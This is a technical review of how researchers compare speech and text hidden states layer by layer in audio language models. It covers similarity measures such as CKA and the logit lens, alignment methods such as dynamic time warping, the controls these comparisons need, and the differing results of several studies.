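# Do speech and text representations converge in the middle layers of audio language models?

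## How speech and text enter the same language model

An audio language model takes speech or other sound as input, alone or with text. Most start as text models already trained on a very large amount of writing. Developers attach a component that converts recordings into vectors the text model can process, then train the combination further. In the resulting model, a spoken question and its written version pass through the same layers, with the same weights.

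Audio language models tend to answer a question less accurately from speech than from text, even when the words are identical. One possible reason is that the vectors computed from speech never quite become the kind that the layers learned to process, or do so only partway through the network.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) converts 282 short text prompts into synthetic speech. Each prompt has a single correct completion, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is".

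A tokenizer first cuts the written sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token and rarer words split into pieces, so this sentence becomes about five tokens. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes audio, images and video as well as text, has 151,643 regular text tokens in its vocabulary (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*). An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector of a few thousand numbers.

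These vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that for position $i$ and layer $\ell$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_i^{(\ell)}.$$

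Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one position a hidden state. A text state is a hidden state computed from written text, and a speech state is one computed from speech. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. At the position of "is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

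A state holds more than its own word. The state at "France" also contains information from "The capital of", and training pushes it towards a prediction of what follows. Comparing speech states with text states therefore compares context and predictions as well as the words.

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) count the output of the embedding table as layer 0 and the blocks of Qwen2.5-Omni as layers 1 to 28. With this numbering, the middle layers, roughly the second and third quarters of the stack, are layers 8 to 21.

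### Speech as continuous vectors

A recording has no tokens to look up in the language model's embedding table. The more common solution is to supply vectors directly. An encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and an adapter shortens the sequence and maps the vectors to the language model's input width.

Qwen2-Audio, an 8.2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, first converts the waveform into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and one column every 10 milliseconds (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*). The spectrogram goes into an encoder initialised from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The encoder's first layers halve the number of columns, so it produces one vector every 20 milliseconds. A pooling layer halves the number again, so each vector reaching the language model covers about 40 milliseconds of sound. Qwen2.5-Omni uses the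 same encoder and spacing.

Other developers shorten the sequence more. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built research models with a Whisper encoder and an adapter of two fully connected layers, which shortens the sequence by a factor of five. They then join the speech vectors and any text embeddings into one sequence, which the language model processes as usual. Mistral's audio models, described in *Voxtral* (2025), shorten the sequence by a factor of four. Without this shortening, half an hour of audio at 50 vectors a second would take up 90,000 positions, far beyond the model's limit of 32,000. The adapter in the smaller Voxtral model has only 25 million parameters, compared with 640 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the language model.

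Three features of this design affect what we can conclude from a comparison with text. First, the speech vectors can lie anywhere in the input space and need not match any vocabulary entry. Second, they are already far from raw sound when they reach the language model. Whisper's encoder uses attention in both directions over stretches of up to 30 seconds, so the vector for the opening consonant of "capital" can already reflect the end of the word. (The Qwen Team cut this span to two seconds for Qwen2.5-Omni so that the model can process audio as it arrives.) Some of the resemblance to text may therefore come from the encoder, and only experiments with different encoders can settle whether it does. Third, the training objective that Chu and colleagues give for Qwen2-Audio scores only the prediction of text tokens, so nothing in it directly requires the states at speech positions to resemble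 words.

### Speech as discrete tokens

The alternative is to convert speech into discrete tokens, like those used for text, before it enters the language model. *SPIRIT LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) does this with Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters. It uses HuBERT, an encoder trained on recordings without transcripts, and replaces each of HuBERT's output vectors with the nearest of 501 units, which join the text tokens in the model's vocabulary. The units track phonetic detail, and none stands for a word. HuBERT produces 25 units a second, and *SPIRIT LM* deletes immediate repeats, so a long vowel may shrink to a single token.

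Discrete tokens make interleaved training possible, which mixes speech and text within a sentence. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model receives "the cat" as text, then the speech tokens for a recording of "sat on", then "the mat" as text, with a marker at each switch. The model always predicts the next token, so to continue correctly across a switch, it has to use the meaning of speech to predict text, and the reverse. The method's inventors hoped that it would teach the model to align speech with text.

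In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) trained the SIMS family of models on the same principle, starting from several sizes of Qwen2.5 and from Llama 3.2. They draw the length of each speech segment from a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten words, and add segments until speech covers 30% of the words. Each word in a sequence appears as either speech or text, never both. The model is therefore not trained directly on transcription, although the developers use time-aligned transcripts to decide where to switch between speech and text.

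Here the model must predict the next token at speech positions too, and in the middle of a speech segment that token is another speech unit. If the word "France" shows up in the state at such a position halfway through the layers, it is not what the model must predict next. In Voxtral, by contrast, half of the examples in the initial training on audio pair a stretch of speech with its transcript, which the model must reproduce, so it is less surprising when a word becomes readable inside that model.

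### How many positions a word takes

Speech takes up many more positions than its transcript, whichever design the developers choose. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the transcripts of 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings average 3.32 tokens per second of speech. Whisper produces 50 vectors per second, about 15 times as many.

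Speech also takes more tokens than text in Spirit LM's training data. Nguyen and colleagues had both speech and transcripts for 111,000 hours, which came to 7.0 billion speech tokens and 1.4 billion text tokens, a ratio of five to one. That is 17.5 speech tokens and 3.5 text tokens a second. For SIMS, Maimon and colleagues list 67 million tokens for LibriSpeech's 960 hours, or about 19 a second.

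A frame rate here is the number of speech positions the language model receives per second. The table applies these rates to the five-word example sentence, which lasts two seconds at an assumed speaking rate of 2.5 words per second.

| Input | Positions per second | Positions per word | Positions for "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Whisper encoder, not shortened | 50 | 20 | 100 |
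| Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| SIMS | about 19 | 8 | 39 |
| Spirit LM | about 17.5 | 7 | 35 |
| Voxtral | 12.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Whisper encoder, shortened by five | 10 | 4 | 20 |

These averages include pauses. Sternberg and colleagues found a median of six speech tokens per word in a SIMS model, somewhat below the average of eight. Even at the lowest rate in the table, the word "France" has about four speech states and one text state, and the boundaries between spoken words are often blurred. Any claim that speech and text representations become alike therefore depends on which speech states are compared with which text state.

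### What it would mean for speech and text to converge

The idea that speech and text representations converge comes partly from work on images. In several vision-language models, researchers have found that the states computed from image tokens come to resemble text in the middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes more generally that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its intermediate layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. If this holds for speech, the states computed from a recording of "The capital of France is" should become more similar to those computed from the same words typed, around the middle layers.

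"More like" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The plainest meaning is geometric similarity: speech states and text states of the same words point in similar directions, or have a similar arrangement among themselves. A common score is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. A high score alone proves little, since two unrelated states in the same model may also score high. Wu and colleagues therefore use a relative test. The state for an input should be closer to the state for its match than to the state for some unrelated input:

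$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{speech}}, h_{\text{same words}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{speech}}, h_{\text{other words}}).$$

Convergence may also mean that words become readable from the speech states. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the cheapest way to check. It takes a state from a middle layer and applies the normalisation and output matrix that the model normally applies only at the end:

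$$p^{(\ell)}(\text{token} \mid i) = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right).$$

If "France" ranks near the top at a position where the speaker is saying it, the state there already points towards that word in the form the model uses for its output. The main advantage of the logit lens is that it requires no training, but it misses information stored in any other form, so failing to find a word this way does not show that the word is absent.

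A linear probe can detect some of what the logit lens misses. It is a simple classifier, one matrix and a softmax, trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Sternberg and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 5 million speech positions, with the spoken word as the label. A probe can find words in whatever directions the model stores them, but this makes its success weaker evidence of convergence. The words must be present in some form if the model can answer spoken questions at all, and a probe trained on speech states may pick up directions that text states never use. The logit lens comes closer to testing whether speech has taken on the form of text.

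In the most demanding sense of convergence, the model uses speech states as it uses text states. Geometric similarity and readable states don't establish this, because later layers can ignore a word that is legible in a state. Sternberg and colleagues make no causal claim from their own readings. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish geometric alignment from what they call functional equivalence, where a spoken question and its written version lead the model to the same answer. To test for use, researchers have to change the states and observe the output, or at least compare the model's answers to spoken and written questions.

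The comparison of answers gives the accuracy gap, which many papers call the modality gap: accuracy on text input minus accuracy on the same content spoken. For a set $D$ of questions, let $t_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly from text and 0 if it does not, and let $s_i$ be the same score for speech. The definition that Hsu and colleagues use then comes to

$$\Delta_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}(t_i - s_i).$$

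The accuracy gap between text and speech is a net figure, so it can hide how often the two disagree. On 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 correctly only from speech. The gap is 12.6 points, but whether the model was right depended on the form of the input for 340 questions, about a third of the total.

Xiang and colleagues compared their audio language models on speech with the original text models on text, and found an average decline of 25%. About a third of the decline (8.79%) occurred because the extra training made the models worse on text too. The remaining 16.46% is the accuracy gap between text and speech within the same trained model. Only this part could result from a difference between speech states and text states.

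## How a long speech sequence is compared with a short text

To measure how much speech states differ from text states, researchers first have to decide which states to compare. The methods used for translated sentences and images do not carry over well to speech. Studies of translated sentences can use a single vector per sentence, but that cannot show whether the spoken "France" matches the written "France". Studies of images can compare each patch with every word of a caption, because a caption does not list the patches in order. Doing the same with speech would ignore word order, which is the best clue to which speech states match which words.

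The difference in length between the two sequences depends on the model. In *ALAS*, Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four audio language models a recording with a 109-token transcript from LibriSQA, a spoken question-answering benchmark. Three of the models represented the recording with about 800 speech states. The fourth, SALMONN, whose adapter outputs only about three vectors a second, used about 88 states, fewer than the number of tokens in the transcript.

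Even with exact word boundaries, no single speech state is the obvious counterpart of a text token, because a spoken word takes time to become identifiable. Sternberg and colleagues found that the logit lens favours "why" at some positions within "white", and "king" at some positions within "kingdom", before the full word appears. Nguyen and colleagues found that speech and text in Spirit LM match most closely towards the end of each word.

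### Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and CKA

Let $x$ be a speech state and $y$ a text state. The two simplest measures are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},\qquad d(x,y)=\|x-y\|.$$

Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the vectors, since

$$d(x,y)^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos(x,y).$$

If the speech and text vectors both grow from layer to layer, as vectors in a residual stream often do, the distance between them can increase even while their directions converge. Xiang and colleagues observed both effects, so whether speech "approaches" text can depend on whether the measure is distance or direction.

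Both measures compare vectors coordinate by coordinate. If a model stored the same relations among words in different directions for speech and for text, both would miss it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, can detect this kind of similarity because it never compares a speech state with a text state directly. Put $n$ speech states in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the matching text states in the rows of $Y$, and subtract the average row from each matrix. Then compute the dot products between all pairs of speech states, $K=XX^\top$, and between all pairs of text states, $L=YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of numbers:

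$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling a whole set does not change the score. Suppose a sentence has the text states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and its speech states are the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The last two columns of the table give the output of a neuron with input weights (1, 0).

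| Text state | Speech state | Cosine | Neuron's output, text | Neuron's output, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Rotation preserves every dot product within a set, so $K=L$ and CKA is 1, even though each speech state is at a right angle to its text state. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotation because separately trained networks do not arrange their neurons in the same order. But in an audio language model, speech and text pass through the same weights, and the neuron in the table responds differently to the two, so a CKA of 1 does not mean that later layers can process speech the way they process text.

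CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most, so it is sensitive to outliers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving one point far enough away can bring the score for two large and otherwise identical sets close to zero. It also shows that CKA between networks can be raised or lowered with little effect on how the networks behave.

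For short sentences, the bigger problem is that unrelated data can score high. With two states per set, CKA is always 1, because subtracting the average leaves two opposite vectors in each. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For two sets of $n$ states with $p$ dimensions each, it simplifies to

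$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

Two unrelated sets of 30 random states in 3,000 dimensions would score 0.99 on standard CKA. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, so unrelated sets of them score lower, but still above zero, and a study has to measure this baseline. Murphy and colleagues compared image models with magnetic recordings of brain activity, and standard CKA was the same whether or not the recordings matched the images. A corrected version, debiased CKA, gave about zero for shuffled and random data.

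### Matching speech states to text tokens

Averaging is the easiest way to deal with unequal lengths. In their first analysis, Xiang and colleagues average all $T_s$ speech states at a layer and all $T_t$ text states at the same layer, and compare the results:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{i=1}^{T_s}x_i,\qquad \bar{y}=\frac{1}{T_t}\sum_{j=1}^{T_t}y_j.$$

Averaging requires no matching, but it assumes that the average preserves what matters about the sentence. It also weights speech by duration, so at 25 positions a second, a one-second pause counts as much as two or three words.

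A component that all states share can also swamp the content. Take the text states (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the unrelated speech states (10, 2) and (10, −3). The first coordinate is the same everywhere and says nothing about the words. The averages are (10, 0) and (10, −0.5), and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100}{10\times\sqrt{100.25}}\approx 0.999.$$

Averaging has cancelled most of the second coordinate, the only one that distinguishes the states. Comparing individual states does not solve the problem, because all four speech-text pairs have a cosine above 0.92.

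In a second analysis, Xiang and colleagues match each text token to the most similar speech state at the same layer. Their Alignment Path Score averages these best similarities over all tokens and all $N$ layers:

$$\text{APS}=\frac{1}{N\,T_t}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{T_t}\max_i\,\cos\left(x_i^{(\ell)},y_j^{(\ell)}\right).$$

This assumes that the most similar speech state belongs to the right word. The order of the matches provides a check, because the method doesn't require successive tokens to match successive speech states. In the fully trained models, the rank correlation between the positions of the tokens and of their matches averaged 0.85, where 1 would be perfect order. However, the score is still an average of maxima, so it tends to be higher when each token has 800 candidates than when it has 88, even if none of them belongs to the token's word.

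Dynamic time warping makes the order a requirement. It finds the cheapest path through the table of distances between all speech states and all text states, and the path can never go backwards in either sequence. In the recurrence that *An Unsupervised Probability Model for Speech-to-Translation Alignment of Low-Resource Languages* (2016) gives, the cost of the best path up to speech state $i$ and text token $j$ is

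$$w_{i,j}=d(x_i,y_j)+\min\{w_{i-1,j},\;w_{i-1,j-1},\;w_{i,j-1}\}.$$

At each step, the path can match the next speech state to the same token, move to the next state and the next token, or match the next token to the same speech state. Once the table is full, the algorithm traces the path with the smallest total distance back from the last cell to the first. The method assumes that both sequences have the same content in the same order, which is reasonable for a recording and its transcript. But it returns a path for any two sequences, including a recording and the transcript of a different one.

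Hsu and colleagues compute one path per question from cosine distances at a single base layer (10 or 20, depending on the benchmark) and use it for every layer. They then average the speech states matched to each token so that speech and text have the same number of rows, as CKA requires. Averaging could make speech look more like text, so they also ran a stricter version that keeps only the middle speech state on the path for each token.

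Forced alignment matches speech to text outside the audio language model. A separate speech recogniser determines when each word starts and ends, and the speech states within that interval are assigned to that word. Mousavi and colleagues and Sternberg and colleagues both take these times from Whisper. They therefore assume that the times are accurate and that the evidence for a word lies within its own interval. The second assumption can fail because an encoder that uses later audio can place evidence for a word before it starts, and a language model that processes the sequence from left to right may identify the word only after it ends.

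Mousavi and colleagues assign each speech state $i$ to the first text token of its word, $c_i$. They take its cosine similarity with each of the $T$ tokens, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that only the relative similarities $z_{ij}$ remain. Their score, ALAS, averages the following over all speech states that fall within a word:

$$\frac{1}{\log T}\left(-\log\frac{e^{z_{i,c_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{z_{ij}}}\right).$$

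Lower scores are better. A state that is equally similar to every token scores 1, and random matches score slightly worse. If the $z_{ij}$ are roughly normally distributed, random matches score $(\log T+\tfrac12)/\log T$ on average, or 1.11 for 109 tokens, so a score of 1.05 can still be better than chance.

Sternberg and colleagues use the same kind of interval but take the maximum over it. In their main test, a word counts as recovered if it ranks among the top ten at any position in its interval, at any layer. With the logit lens, this rule recovered 61.7% of words in a SIMS model based on Llama 3.2. Using only the last position of each word recovered 33.9%, and using only the first recovered 9.2%. A maximum suits evidence that appears briefly and at different points in different words, and the 33.9% recovered from the last position alone shows that the maximum did not create the effect.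 However, the maximum gives long words and models with high frame rates more chances to produce a match.

### The controls a study needs

A study has to run the same procedure on mismatched pairs to find out how high unrelated sentences score. Mousavi and colleagues paired recordings with the transcripts of other recordings, using 80 pairs for each model and task. On LibriSQA, three models' scores worsened by 0.18 to 0.23, while SALMONN's did not change significantly. The wrong transcript should be that of a similar sentence. Otherwise, the difference may reflect the topic more than the words. In one test, Hsu and colleagues exchange questions only within the same subject or category.

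Shuffling the positions of the text tokens within a sentence keeps the topic constant but breaks the match between individual words. Hsu and colleagues do this 20 times per question, apply each shuffle at every pair of layers, and subtract the average shuffled result from the unshuffled one. This control is not enough by itself, because shuffling also destroys the order of the sentence. Neighbouring states tend to resemble each other in both speech and text, so even two unrelated sentences could beat the shuffled baseline if both are in their original order. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) state the assumption behind such baselines, which is that every pairing of the items is equally likely if there is no real relationship. Consecutive words in a sentence violate this assumption, so a study also needs mismatched sentences as a control.

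Studies that look for words in speech states also have to allow for word frequency, since a model may rank "the" or "is" highly almost anywhere. For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues draw 20 other words that are about equally common in written text and search for them by the same rule. The search covers 168 places (six positions in each of 28 layers). If a wrong word had a 0.1% chance of appearing in each place and the places were independent, the search would find it about 15% of the time. Neighbouring layers and positions are not independent, so only a control that goes through the same search can give the true rate.

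The same reasoning applies whenever researchers select the best match to report. Gröger and colleagues show that picking the most similar pair of layers inflates the score, and that the inflation grows with the number of pairs. Comparing 29 speech layers with 29 text layers (counting the embeddings as a layer) gives 841 pairs. They correct for this by breaking the pairing between the two sets of data and repeating the whole procedure, including the selection.

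For dynamic time warping, that would mean finding a new path for every wrong transcript. Hsu and colleagues instead fix the path before they shuffle. They argue that a path that fits other layers badly can only lower CKA there, so it cannot create a peak in the middle layers. However, a path fitted at layer 10 or 20, both in the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni, may suit the middle layers better than the early ones and so exaggerate the difference between them. Hsu and colleagues tried layers 0, 5, 10 and 20 as the base, but for that test they report how regularly the best-matching text layer advances with the speech layer, not how high CKA rises. Word times from a separate recogniser avoid this problem because they are the same for every layer and do not depend on the states being compared.

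## Similarity between speech and text states across layers

Researchers have measured the similarity of speech and text states layer by layer in more than a dozen audio language models. Most found that the two become more alike after the first few layers. In some studies similarity then keeps rising to the last layer, while in others it levels off in the middle layers. In one study, however, it falls from the start. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which states the researchers compare and how they measure similarity.

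### Early results from Spirit LM and three multilingual models

Spirit LM (2024) published one of the first layer-by-layer profiles of similarity between speech and text states. At each layer, it compared the speech and text states of the same words and kept the highest similarity. This score rose from layer 2 to layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. Keeping the highest value inflates the score, but inflation alone cannot explain the rise, because a version of the model trained without interleaved sentences showed no such alignment when scored the same way.

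Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) covered far more languages in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* They ran roughly 250 to 350 sentences in each of 30 languages from FLEURS, a set of recordings with transcripts, through three models: the translation model SeamlessM4T, the sentence-embedding model SONAR, and SALMONN. SeamlessM4T and SONAR have separate encoders for speech and text, while SALMONN passes both through the same layers.

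They measure similarity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). They average the states of each sentence into one speech vector and one text vector, and in each set of vectors they keep only the directions that account for 90% of the variation. They then find weighted combinations of the speech directions and of the text directions that rise and fall together from sentence to sentence, and average the correlations. SVCCA ignores rotation, as CKA does, and also unequal stretching, so it can compare networks of different widths. Because it ignores both, a high SVCCA score is even weaker evidence than a high CKA score that speech and text use the same directions.

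In all three models, similarity dips over the first layers and then rises. Lee and colleagues attribute the dip to specialised early layers, which mostly handle syntax in text networks and handle acoustic properties, such as the speaker's voice, in speech encoders. This explanation fits SeamlessM4T and SONAR better than SALMONN, where speech has already passed through two encoders before the first shared layer. SALMONN's curve also flattens and drops slightly in the later layers. The proposed reason is that SALMONN produces only text, so its last layers move away from what speech and text have in common.

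The SALMONN curve is weaker evidence than it looks. SALMONN accepts speech only together with text, so Lee and colleagues fed it both as one sequence and split the states afterwards. In a model that reads from left to right, the second part can take in information from the first through attention, which alone could make the two sets of states more similar.

They also measured similarity just before and just after each model shortens the speech. SONAR's method, which pools a whole sentence into one vector, narrowed the difference between speech and text most. But SONAR's training directly penalises the distance between matching speech and text vectors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pooling from that of the penalty. The modules in SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, which shorten speech by a fixed factor, narrowed the difference slightly, and only in languages with medium or large amounts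 of training data. Since the score uses sentence averages, merely averaging neighbouring vectors would leave it unchanged, so this gain must come from how the modules transform the vectors rather than from the shorter sequence itself.

At the last layer of SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, a written sentence is usually more similar to its closest written translation than to a recording of that sentence in the same language. In SONAR, the recording is closer for most languages.

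### Rising cosine similarity in eight trained models

Xiang and colleagues trained their own models, starting from four text models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama with 3 and 8 billion). They trained each in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of the language model, while LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here with 9 to 20 million parameters. They trained all eight resulting models on the same 637,283 samples, each with an instruction in both spoken and written form and a written response. The spoken instructions totaled 1,604 hours of synthetic speech. They then gave each model 4,947 test questions as both speech and text, and averaged the states of each question at every layer.

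Cosine similarity between the averaged speech and text states increased with depth in all eight models, with no peak in the middle layers. It was also higher at every layer in later training checkpoints. Euclidean distance also increased with depth, slowly in the early layers and faster in the deep ones. More training reduced the distance slightly, but it still increased with depth.

The matches between individual tokens and speech states also depend on the measure. The rank correlation between their positions was 0.85 with cosine similarity and 0.70 with Euclidean distance, and the two measures matched 59% of tokens to the same speech state. The order of the matches improved during training, and Xiang and colleagues call it spontaneous because it emerged from end-to-end training.

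The same pattern appears in Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba trained in several stages on far more varied tasks. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both rise with depth, and the rank correlation is 0.79.

### A band of high CKA in the middle layers

Hsu and colleagues used a different measure and got a different result. They studied four models using spoken and written versions of two benchmarks: SpeechMMLU, which tests knowledge across school and university subjects, and the part of VoiceBench adapted from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. For each question, they matched speech states to text tokens with dynamic time warping, then computed CKA between every speech layer and every text layer. The resulting grid can show, for example, whether speech at layer 12 is most similar to text at layer 18.

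In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech states in layers 0 to 9 do not closely resemble text states at any layer. Similarity is much higher in layers 10 to 21, where a speech layer resembles several text layers about equally well (roughly six on SpeechMMLU). After layer 21, successive speech layers are often most similar to the same text layer.

MiniCPM-o, OpenBMB's model for images, speech and text, has a similar band, but its position depends on the benchmark. It covers layers 4 to 20 on SpeechMMLU and layers 13 to 23 on BBH. This difference may come from the questions in each benchmark, or from the method, since Hsu and colleagues fitted the matching path at layer 10 for SpeechMMLU and at layer 20 for BBH. Fitting the path at the same layer for both benchmarks would distinguish between these explanations.

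To rule out an effect of averaging, the researchers repeated the test with a single speech state per token, on 100 questions for each model and benchmark. They measured how much CKA rose from the early layers to the middle layers, and the width of the band (the number of text layers that reach at least 95% of a speech layer's best score). They subtracted the result for shuffled text tokens from both measures.

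A second test computed CKA across the 100 questions using one speech state and one text state from the end of each question, so it needed no matching. Its baseline paired each spoken question with a different written question from the same subject or category.

| Model and benchmark | Rise in CKA, minus shuffled tokens | Band width, minus shuffled tokens | Rise in CKA, minus wrong questions | Band width, minus wrong questions |
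|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 0.095 | 7.6 | 0.030 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BBH | 0.098 | 5.6 | 0.008 | −0.7 |
| MiniCPM-o, SpeechMMLU | 0.134 | 5.2 | 0.052 | −0.5 |
| MiniCPM-o, BBH | 0.092 | 5.5 | −0.003 | −3.3 |

In the test with matched tokens, the 95% confidence intervals for the rise and the width lie above zero in all four cases, so averaging did not create the band. In the test without matching, only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU met all the criteria that Hsu and colleagues had set, and they report no confidence intervals for this test.

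The mixed result does not refute the band, because the two tests measure different things. A state at the end of a question summarises the whole question, and speech and text could match word by word without arranging whole questions in the same way. The rise also depends on the early layers, because similarity can't increase much if questions are already arranged similarly there.

The matched-token test still lacks a control with mismatched sentences. This control would align a spoken question with the wrong written question and compute CKA token by token. Until someone runs it, part of the band could reflect how states change gradually along any sentence.

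The controls also compare the middle layers only with the early layers, not with the late ones. They therefore show that similarity rises from the early to the middle layers, but not how much it declines afterwards.

In LLaMA-Omni, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, CKA is high between almost all speech and text layers. It ranges from 0.51 to 0.82 on BBH and from 0.40 to 0.66 on SpeechMMLU. Only the first two text layers score clearly lower. On SpeechMMLU, every speech layer, including layer 0, is most similar to text layer 15. The speech vectors that enter the model may therefore already resemble text states from the middle of the network. This would make sense because the vectors come from a Whisper encoder and carry context from the surrounding speech, whereas text embeddings carry no context. However, Hsu and colleagues did not run the shuffled baseline on LLaMA-Omni, and scores this uniform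 could also come from unrelated states.

Qwen2-Audio has no band of high speech-text similarity in its middle layers. The best similarity scores for speech layers 10 to 21 stay at or below 0.07 on SpeechMMLU and 0.13 on BBH. The scores climb only near the end of the network, where the last speech layer gets 0.66 on BBH and 0.45 on SpeechMMLU. Hsu and colleagues call this pattern "Representation Failure".

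They also compared what each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni adds to speech states with what it adds to text states. For every layer, the speech update was most similar to the text update from the same layer. The cosine similarity between these updates averaged 0.33 on SpeechMMLU and 0.30 on BBH, compared with 0.03 for updates from different layers. So each layer changes speech and text in partly the same way, even though speech states at one layer resemble text states at several. It is unclear how much of this depends on the words, because a layer may add a similar vector whatever the input. Only a comparison of speech and text from mismatched questions would show how large that effect is.

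### Scores for individual words and for response tokens

The ALAS score of Mousavi and colleagues measures whether a speech state is more similar to the text token for its own word than to the other tokens in the transcript. In Qwen2-Audio, the score was highest at layer 32, the last layer, on tasks that depend on the meaning of the words, and at layer 16 on emotion recognition. In the Qwen-Omni model they tested, it was highest at layer 22 on two of the three tasks and at layer 27 on the third. The curves have broad plateaus, so the exact layer matters little, but of these best layers, only layer 16 is in the middle of the network.

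An earlier version of the study scored alignment differently, by finding the best order-preserving path between speech and text at each layer and measuring how far it strayed from the word times given by Whisper. On spoken question answering, the path in Qwen2-Audio was somewhat closer to those times at the input than in the layers just after it. It strayed far from them at layer 5, then moved closer in later layers. Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of early dip with SVCCA. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that Whisper's output is already rich in meaning and that the first layers of the language model transform it in a way that temporarily reduces the match.

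For emotion recognition, alignment weakened in the last few layers. Mousavi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies less on the words when the task depends on tone of voice. But the questions are about audiobook passages from LibriSpeech, while the emotion task uses acted dialogues from IEMOCAP. Running both tasks on the same recordings would show whether the task or the speech causes the difference in alignment.

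In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that cosine similarity between speech and text states decreased with depth on both of their benchmarks. They used an internal version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal with a 7-billion-parameter text model. They attribute the decrease to small differences between speech and text that accumulate from layer to layer.

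This comparison, however, uses the states of text tokens in the answer, not speech states. Wang and colleagues had the model answer the written question. They then fed that answer back to the model twice, once after the written question and once after the spoken one, and compared the states at each token of the answer. The tokens are identical in both runs, so their embeddings are too, and the similarity before the first layer is exactly 1. It can only fall from there, as attention brings in information from the two versions of the question. The curve measures how much the form of the question affects the states of the answer, so speech and text states could still converge within the question itself.

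### Why the profiles differ

| Study | Models | States compared | Measure | Similarity with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM's developers | Spirit LM | Same word | Highest similarity | Rises from layer 2 to 20 |
| Lee and colleagues | SALMONN | Sentence averages | SVCCA | Dips, rises, then drops slightly |
| Xiang and colleagues | Eight trained models, Qwen2-Audio | Sentence averages | Cosine similarity | Rises |
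| Xiang and colleagues | Eight trained models, Qwen2-Audio | Sentence averages | Euclidean distance | Falls (distance grows) |
| Hsu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o | Matched tokens | CKA | Rises into a middle band |
| Hsu and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | Matched tokens | CKA | High at most layers |
| Hsu and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Matched tokens | CKA | Very low until the last layers |
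| Mousavi and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Same word | ALAS | Best at layer 32, or 16 for emotion |
| Wang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal | Identical answer tokens | Cosine similarity | Falls |

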